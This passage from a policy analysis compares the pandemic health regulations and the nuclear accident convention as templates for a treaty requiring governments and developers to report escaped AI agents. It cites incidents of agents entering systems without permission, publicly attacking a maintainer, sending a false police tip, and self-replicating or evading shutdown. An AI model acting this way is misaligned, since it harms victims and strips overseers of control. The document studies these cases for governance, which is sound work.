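| Trigger | A listed disease, or two yes answers to four questions | A release of radioactive material that could cross a border and matter for another state's safety |
| Who must notify | The state where the event is happening | The state whose facilities, or whose companies, had the accident |
| Who must be told | WHO | States that are or may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, and the IAEA itself |
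| Time limit | 24 hours after the assessment | "Forthwith" |
| Reports from outsiders | WHO can ask the government to verify them | No provision |
| Disputes | Every step needs consent | After a year, either side can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless a state has opted out |

A state's duty to report under the convention covers accidents at facilities of "persons or legal entities under its jurisdiction or control", including reactors "wherever located". This would remove state A's excuse in the case above, because the developer is a company under A's jurisdiction wherever its model is running. States B and C might share the duty, because the hosting companies are under their jurisdiction.

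Notifying affected states directly saves time, but the notifying state has to know which states those are. Wind forecasts show where a radioactive cloud is heading, but State A would have no such forecast for its lost model, so it would have to warn every state or rely on a central office to do so.

The convention has worked well when there was nothing to hide. When an earthquake and tsunami hit Japan on 11 March 2011 and damaged the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, the IAEA's earthquake centre alerted its emergency staff within an hour, according to IAEA (2011). They reached Japan's official contact point 39 minutes later, and other governments received a first official message 2 hours and 20 minutes after the earthquake. But Japan supplied its information under Article 3, which covers voluntary notice, so even the most serious reactor accident since Chernobyl did not test the mandatory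 duty in Article 2.

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal not normally found in the air. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* describes the release as considerable, although the levels were harmless to people in the countries that measured them. German experts calculated that it had probably come from the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, but they could not exclude other parts of southern Russia. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, denied responsibility. France's nuclear regulator, ASN, noted that no country had told the IAEA it was the source, "as required by the 1986 convention". An international commission examined the evidence but reached no joint conclusion, which ENSREG, the group of European nuclear regulators,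 said it regretted.

ASN's interpretation of the convention is a little too confident. The duty to report applies only if a release could be significant for another state's radiological safety, and the radiation levels measured abroad were harmless. A government could therefore argue that it never had to report, much as Russia could argue over Irkutsk that an undiagnosed pneumonia was not notifiable. The counterargument is that the convention also covers releases that "may" have such effects, and nobody could have been sure on the first day how far the cloud would travel or how strong it would be.

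In 2017 most European countries at least knew from their own air filters that something had happened. AI has no clear equivalent, and the public logs that Transluce studied did not reveal the Medicare break-in.

### Which parts resemble a reactor accident

In some respects, an escaped AI agent is more like a reactor accident than an outbreak. A government can license an AI developer, inspect its facilities and order it to keep records, as it can with a reactor operator, but it can't regulate a bat that carries a virus this way. Most outbreaks begin naturally, so a government can report one without admitting fault, though it may later face questions about laboratories. A government that reports an escaped agent admits that one of its companies made a mistake, much as the Soviet Union had to admit fault after Chernobyl. The harm also depends on the system's design, so developers of similar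 systems need to know the cause.

After the escape, an agent behaves more like an outbreak than a nuclear accident. Radioactive iodine-131, one of the main dangers in the first weeks after Chernobyl, loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so an eighth is left after 24 days. The agent in the earlier example, whose copies doubled every three days, reached 256 copies in the same time. Unlike radioactive material, an agent can also look for new hosts and react to the people trying to remove it. Once copies are running on other companies' servers, those companies may know more about them than the original developer does.

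The nuclear convention therefore fits the moment when a developer loses control of an agent, because it makes the developer's government responsible. Afterwards, when several governments each hold part of the evidence, the Regulations fit better because WHO's practice of checking outside reports becomes useful. The two models compete less than their advocates sometimes imply. The World Internet Conference and Gomez and colleagues cite both.

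Just Security prefers the nuclear comparison for practical reasons. It proposes agreements between major economies as "the equivalent of nuclear hotlines", which governments could set up within months and without a new treaty body. A regulator that received a warning would have to respond as far as its domestic powers allowed. However, a hotline between two governments would have left out state C unless C had signed a similar agreement.

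Speed matters because, as the World Internet Conference points out, international negotiations take years while AI changes from month to month. Governments can move faster after a crisis. The nuclear convention took five months after Chernobyl, while the revision of the Regulations took ten years. Chatham House (2026) thinks that an AI crisis, possibly a loss of control, could create a similar brief opportunity for agreement. Villalobos and Maas warn that treaties written under such pressure can be poor and are hard to amend later. The nuclear convention has at least one such flaw. Its list of facilities and activities leaves out nuclear weapons, so a state may notify others of a weapons accident but does not have to. An AI treaty drafted in a hurry could easily exempt military laboratories in the same way.

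## What a reporting treaty for AI agents could borrow

Gomez and colleagues have made the most detailed proposal so far for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. It is a flowchart, like Annex 2. Officials work through eight criteria and reach one of three results: escalate (countries must act together), alert (other countries should know) or discard.

| Criterion | What officials decide |
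|---|---|
| AI causation | Did an AI system help to cause the incident? |
| Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, as many do for military systems? |
| Immediate escalation | Did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did its weights leave the developer without permission, or did the developer lose control of it? |
| Pattern | Does it share a cause with earlier incidents, so that officials should judge them together? |
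| Harm | Has the harm reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? |
| Spread | Does containing it take more than one country? |
| Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| Near miss | Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a flaw that other developers or countries share? |

If the answer to the question about immediate escalation is yes, the incident must be reported even if no one has confirmed any harm yet. Gomez and colleagues took this idea from the short list of diseases, such as smallpox, that governments must report from the first case.

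When run on ten incidents, the test produced five escalations, two alerts and three discards. No independent experts judged which of the ten deserved escalation, so the results give no error rate like the one researchers have calculated for Annex 2. They are more useful for showing where the test's wording is weak. The one loss-of-control case concerned a coding agent that researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The case received only an alert, although loss of control is a ground for immediate escalation. Nobody had identified the agent's operator, so nobody could say whether the agent was out of control or following instructions. The scope step excluded a military targeting system because the test applies any exclusions in existing rules. It could also exclude an agent that escaped from a military laboratory.

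Just Security puts more emphasis on speed, proposing a standing network of national AI safety institutes, including China's, that would be bound to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours whenever an AI harm crosses a border. Members of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime already do something similar, keeping contact points open around the clock for each other's investigators. But a rule that applies only once harm crosses a border would miss an escape that has not yet hurt anyone. The institutes may also be among the last to learn of an incident, as Australia's was in September.

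The newest official proposal is much broader. On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models (allAfrica, 2026). Guterres wanted governments to develop it within a year and said that openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that the companies that build these systems must also be accountable (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). None of this yet creates a duty to notify, which would need a deadline and a recipient. Guterres leaves office at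 the end of December, so his successor will have to continue the work.

Most countries would be starting from very little. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for notifying others of AI risks across borders. It recommends cross-border contact points, criteria for escalation and deadlines for responding, but doesn't specify what these should be. The Regulations already contain provisions that could serve as a first draft for most of them.

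### Who reports, and to whom

A treaty could copy the chain of reporting in the Regulations, but the chain would have to start with companies. Gomez and colleagues conclude that reporting must be mandatory because developers are nearly alone in seeing most AI hazards early and have the least reason to report them. Each government would require the developers and hosting companies under its jurisdiction to report to a national contact office. The duty should cover models still in testing. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Bogantes Zamora and Finlay (2026) ask for incidents to be reported if they arise "after deployment". That limit would have left out the agent that entered the Medicare portal.

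The government would then notify an international body and any state it believes the agent has reached. The Regulations tie this duty to events on a state's own territory. The nuclear convention's wording would work better because it would cover the company's system wherever it runs.

Companies should also have to warn the victim directly. Otherwise their own government could be the only one warned, and it might withhold the warning to protect its secrets. Governments will probably resist this rule, because an American developer, for example, could end up telling a foreign ministry about a weakness in American technology before the US government had decided what to say.

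The national focal point is worth copying, but with more power than many of these offices have now. The treaty could reverse the default, so that the office sends the notice at the deadline unless a minister forbids it in writing, which would leave a record. Foreign ministries may object even to this, since a technical office would be speaking for the state.

No existing body could easily take on WHO's role. The network of AI safety institutes has the technical staff but few members, and China is not among them. Nearly every government belongs to the UN, but it has no office that compares server logs from different countries.

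### When the clock starts

The 24-hour limit in the Regulations is short enough, but it starts only when officials finish their assessment. An AI treaty could start the limit when anyone at the company or in the government first records a suspicion. Companies log such suspicions, so an investigator could check the date afterwards. This clause would have prohibited OpenAI's 29-day wait before it warned Australia.

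The first notice would only need to include what happened, where, and whom to call. A fuller account could follow after 72 hours and a final one after a month, the schedule the European Union's NIS2 directive sets for significant cybersecurity incidents. If an agent's copies doubled every six hours, there would be 16 times as many after 24 hours, when the first notice was due, and 4,096 times as many after 72 hours.

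But early suspicions are often wrong, and if a written record triggers the reporting deadline, lawyers have a reason to tell engineers to write less down. The treaty could partly fix these problems by letting companies withdraw mistaken notices without penalty, and by having alarms from monitoring software trigger the deadline as well as employees' notes. It would also need to require companies to keep logs, or they could avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. That requirement would conflict with promises to customers, since Anthropic, for example, does not keep some customers' data.

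### The trigger

The following decision instrument is a hypothetical example. It keeps the structure of Annex 2 but replaces its vague questions, such as whether an event is serious, with questions about facts an engineer could check. Gomez and Machado warn in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that thresholds borrowed from legal texts are hard to apply under time pressure.

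Notify within 24 hours of the first suspicion if:

- an AI agent is running and nobody responsible for it can shut it down, or
- the weights of a model above an agreed level of capability have left the developer's control without permission.

For any other incident, answer four questions and notify within 72 hours of the first suspicion if at least two answers are yes:

1. Did an agent enter or change a computer system without the owner's permission?
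2. Was that system in a different country from the developer or from the computer running the agent?
3. Could it happen again, because the model is still in use or the weakness is still open?
4. Did the agent hide what it was doing, or carry on after someone tried to stop it?

Incidents with the same cause count as one.

Two items on the always-notify list come from Gomez and colleagues' grounds for immediate escalation. The list omits another of their grounds, help with weapons, because it involves people misusing a model. Their test is also the source of the rule on common causes, which they adapted from European rules on technology failures at banks.

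| | Medicare portal | Confirmed self-sustaining agent renting servers in two countries | Stolen weights, no sign that they are running |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the always-notify list? | No, OpenAI could switch the agent off | Yes | Yes |
| No permission? | Yes | Not needed | No, a person took them |
| Another country? | Yes | Not needed | Unknown |
| Could happen again? | Yes | Not needed | Perhaps |
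| Hid or carried on? | Unclear | Not needed | No |
| Result | Notify within 72 hours | Notify within 24 hours | Notify within 24 hours |

The instrument works fairly well for the Medicare portal. OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August, so its notice would have been due by 15 August, 26 days before Services Australia received the email. But the same answers would also require notices for many trivial events. If one run in a million entered a foreign website without permission, the billions of runs that OpenAI reviewed would produce thousands of notices. Grouping them by cause would reduce the number, but the company would decide which incidents shared a cause, and it would have a strong incentive to group an alarming incident with trivial ones.

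The result is obviously right for the self-sustaining agent, but only because the case begins with a confirmed agent. The time limit for reporting doesn't start until someone suspects that there is an agent. There may also be no origin state if the agent runs on a published model that an unknown person has modified. The treaty could require hosting companies to look for model files on accounts closed for fraud and to report what they find. The companies would object to the cost, and their customers would object to the search.

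The theft of weights shows why the list is needed. None of the four questions has a clear yes answer for such a theft, and Gomez and colleagues note that California's SB 53 treats stolen weights as a reportable incident only once harm has followed. A notice could at least let hosting companies watch for the file. However, notifying many governments could also alert the thief that the developer has noticed, so a government tracking a foreign spy has a decent reason to wait. An exception for such investigations would be easy to abuse. The list also wouldn't cover weights that a developer publishes, because the developer has given everyone permission to copy them.

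Any reporting agreement would need trials first. In a research study, national focal points assessed invented outbreaks, and AI contact offices could assess invented incidents in the same way at little cost. The World Internet Conference suggests learning from multinational health exercises such as Polaris II, which WHO ran in April 2026.

### Reports from outsiders

The rules that let WHO act on unofficial reports are probably the most valuable to copy. A central office could collect what researchers such as Transluce find in public logs, then warn the owners of the affected sites.

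The office should be able to question the company as well as the government, and it should publish the names of those that miss the deadline. Many governments answer WHO late, and it seldom names them. The treaty should also protect a source's identity by default, which the Regulations do not. If the treaty exposed people like the OpenAI employees who talked to Reuters, such people would soon stop coming forward.

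Anyone can send a false report through an open channel. A competitor or an intelligence agency could invent an incident to force a rival to open its records. An AI agent could also send a false report without anyone intending harm, as when one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. An anonymous report should therefore prompt questions first, and a public statement only after someone has checked it.

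### Confidentiality

Under the Regulations, WHO either shares a government's whole report or holds it back. Different parts of a report about an agent need different handling. Every State Party could learn within a day that an incident had happened and which kind of system it affected. The addresses of the agent's servers and the details of unrepaired weaknesses would go only to those who can act on them, such as hosting companies and the affected state's cybersecurity agency. All States Parties would receive the rest once the owner had repaired the weakness, or after 90 days at most.

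At that point the central office should be required to share the report. Governments rejected the same rule for WHO, but it could reassure offices that worry about how others will use their reports, because they would know in advance when those reports would be shared.

Companies would be tempted to label embarrassing facts as security details. The central office could review such claims, but it would need staff who could tell the difference, and small countries would have to trust it for up to three months. Some of these countries would reasonably ask why the government of a large country with a big hosting industry should see so much more than they do.

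### Protection for those who report

Article 43 failed to protect Uganda because it lets each government decide how much protection it wants from imported disease. An AI treaty should list the allowed measures instead. For the first 90 days after a prompt report, other states could block the agent's addresses and suspend the model version involved, but they could not ban the developer's other products or restrict trade with its country because of the incident. Only governments that reported on time should get this protection. The earlier incentive model suggests that protecting every government would also reduce what a government loses by hiding an incident.

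No government will promise to leave a dangerous product on sale, and a developer whose agents keep breaking into hospital computers should not have 90 days of immunity. The right to suspend a model addresses much of this concern. It would not stop a government from using some other pretext, and a central office could do little except point this out.

Companies fear lawsuits more than travel bans. Aviation investigators examine near misses without assigning blame, and an AI treaty could bar courts from using a report as evidence while letting victims prove their case by other means. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said yes when asked whether an AI developer should pay if its agent hacked a bank there, according to allAfrica. Complete immunity would leave the bank to bear the loss and give the developer less reason to prevent another hack.

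This compromise still leaves companies worse off for reporting, because a victim that hasn't noticed the harm can't sue. Lowering damages after a prompt report and raising them after a late one would reduce this disadvantage.

### Help in exchange for reporting

Some African governments got vaccine in return for reporting meningitis. A treaty for AI agents could similarly reward affected or host states for reporting by sending engineers from the developer, tools for finding copies of the agent, and money for countries without an effective cybersecurity agency. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, which could pay for some of it.

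It is harder to give origin states an incentive to report. The United States and China do not need foreign engineers, but neither can switch off a server in another country. The treaty could require host states to freeze the accounts involved and preserve the files within 24 hours of a properly documented notice. Just Security's proposed agreements include a basic form of this, a minimum duty to respond that every member could meet under its existing laws. A government that had lost control of an agent would then benefit from reporting it early.

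A government could abuse such a promise by describing an exile group's website as a rogue agent and asking the host state to take it down. The notice would therefore have to include technical evidence, and the host state would need the right to refuse and give its reasons. Both safeguards take time, which gives a real rogue agent longer to act.

### Who may declare an emergency

The treaty could copy the rule that lets WHO's Director-General declare an emergency over a government's objection. It should cut the 48 hours allowed for consultation to a few hours and add a lower level of alert for incidents that need attention but aren't emergencies. The health rules lack such a level, but Gomez and colleagues' test includes one. A declaration would release the confidential details to every State Party and allow the office to issue non-binding advice, for instance to banks and hosting companies.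 The declaration could stay private for the first hours if the agent might read it.

Finding the experts would be awkward, because many of the people who understand the most capable models work for the companies that make them. Political opposition would be a bigger problem, since the US government would very likely object to an international AI official as it did to the 2024 health amendments. Governments might accept a weaker clause that let any origin, host or affected state call an emergency meeting but left each government to decide its own response.

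### Consequences for silence

The treaty should not copy the Regulations on enforcement, because they set no penalty for a government that hides an outbreak. The nuclear convention's arbitration clause is a little stronger, but states can opt out of it.

Penalties are more realistic for companies than for states. Each government could fine developers a proportion of their revenue for reporting late, and members could bar persistent offenders from their markets. In a video message to the Barbados summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, a voluntary declaration, before they get access to markets. A state that stayed silent would lose the treaty's protection against retaliation, and the central office would publish when the state learned of the incident and when it reported it.

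A government that is already late in reporting an incident may decide to say nothing at all, so penalties should rise slowly with delay and be much higher for an incident that someone else uncovers. These penalties would not discourage a government from failing to look for incidents. Only the duty to keep logs addresses that problem. Excluding a company from the market also works badly when a country's hospitals and banks already use its models.

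### Whether the United States and China would join

The United States and China have already agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026, and that the talks did not cover export controls on chips. Within a week, both governments announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

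As of 17 November, public statements about the agreement did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, and the threshold for sending one was unclear (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Each government can therefore decide for itself what counts as serious. The same discretion has let health ministries delay reporting for weeks.

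If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese bank and Beijing took it for an attack by the US government, a quick explanation through the channel could still head off retaliation. Bessent similarly said in November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a government could also pass off its own spies' work as a runaway agent's. The other side would want to see logs before believing such an explanation, and neither government has promised to supply any.

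A full treaty looks much less likely in the near future. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and his government has left WHO. China's position is less clear. Researchers from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei contributed to the World Internet Conference's report, which supports cross-border reporting, but the report doesn't represent any government's position and excludes military systems. China's handling of SARS and of the first weeks of COVID-19 also suggests that its officials would struggle to meet a 24-hour reporting deadline, even if China had agreed to it. Both countries would probably accept a duty to warn each other long before they accepted an international official with the right to question them.

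### What a smaller agreement could do

The European Union, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea could start a reporting treaty on their own. They could require any developer that sells to them to report incidents affecting any member, wherever the company is based and whether or not it has released the model. A member that received a report would pass it to the others the next day. The EU already has part of the legal basis, and Australia plans to legislate. OpenAI would find it much harder to give up all six markets than to ignore one.

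Members could also bind their own hosting companies, which matters because these companies can rent servers to agents from any country. They could pay for a small office to collect outside reports and match evidence from different countries. If the illustrative test had applied, Australia would have learned of the Medicare break-in in mid-August, and the other members a day later, without the United States having to sign anything.

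Other countries could join later. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, had never taken part in any discussion on AI, and many of them could not otherwise expect a warning. But each new member increases the risk that a list of unrepaired weaknesses will leak, so the group might have to send new members only the basic alerts at first, and share technical details once their offices could keep those details secure.

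The group would have no leverage over a military laboratory, or over a developer that sells nothing to its members. The US government could also forbid an American company, on national security grounds, to disclose an incident, forcing the company to break one country's law or another's. The group would learn of an agent that escaped in any of these cases only if it reached a server or a victim in a member country and someone there recognised it.
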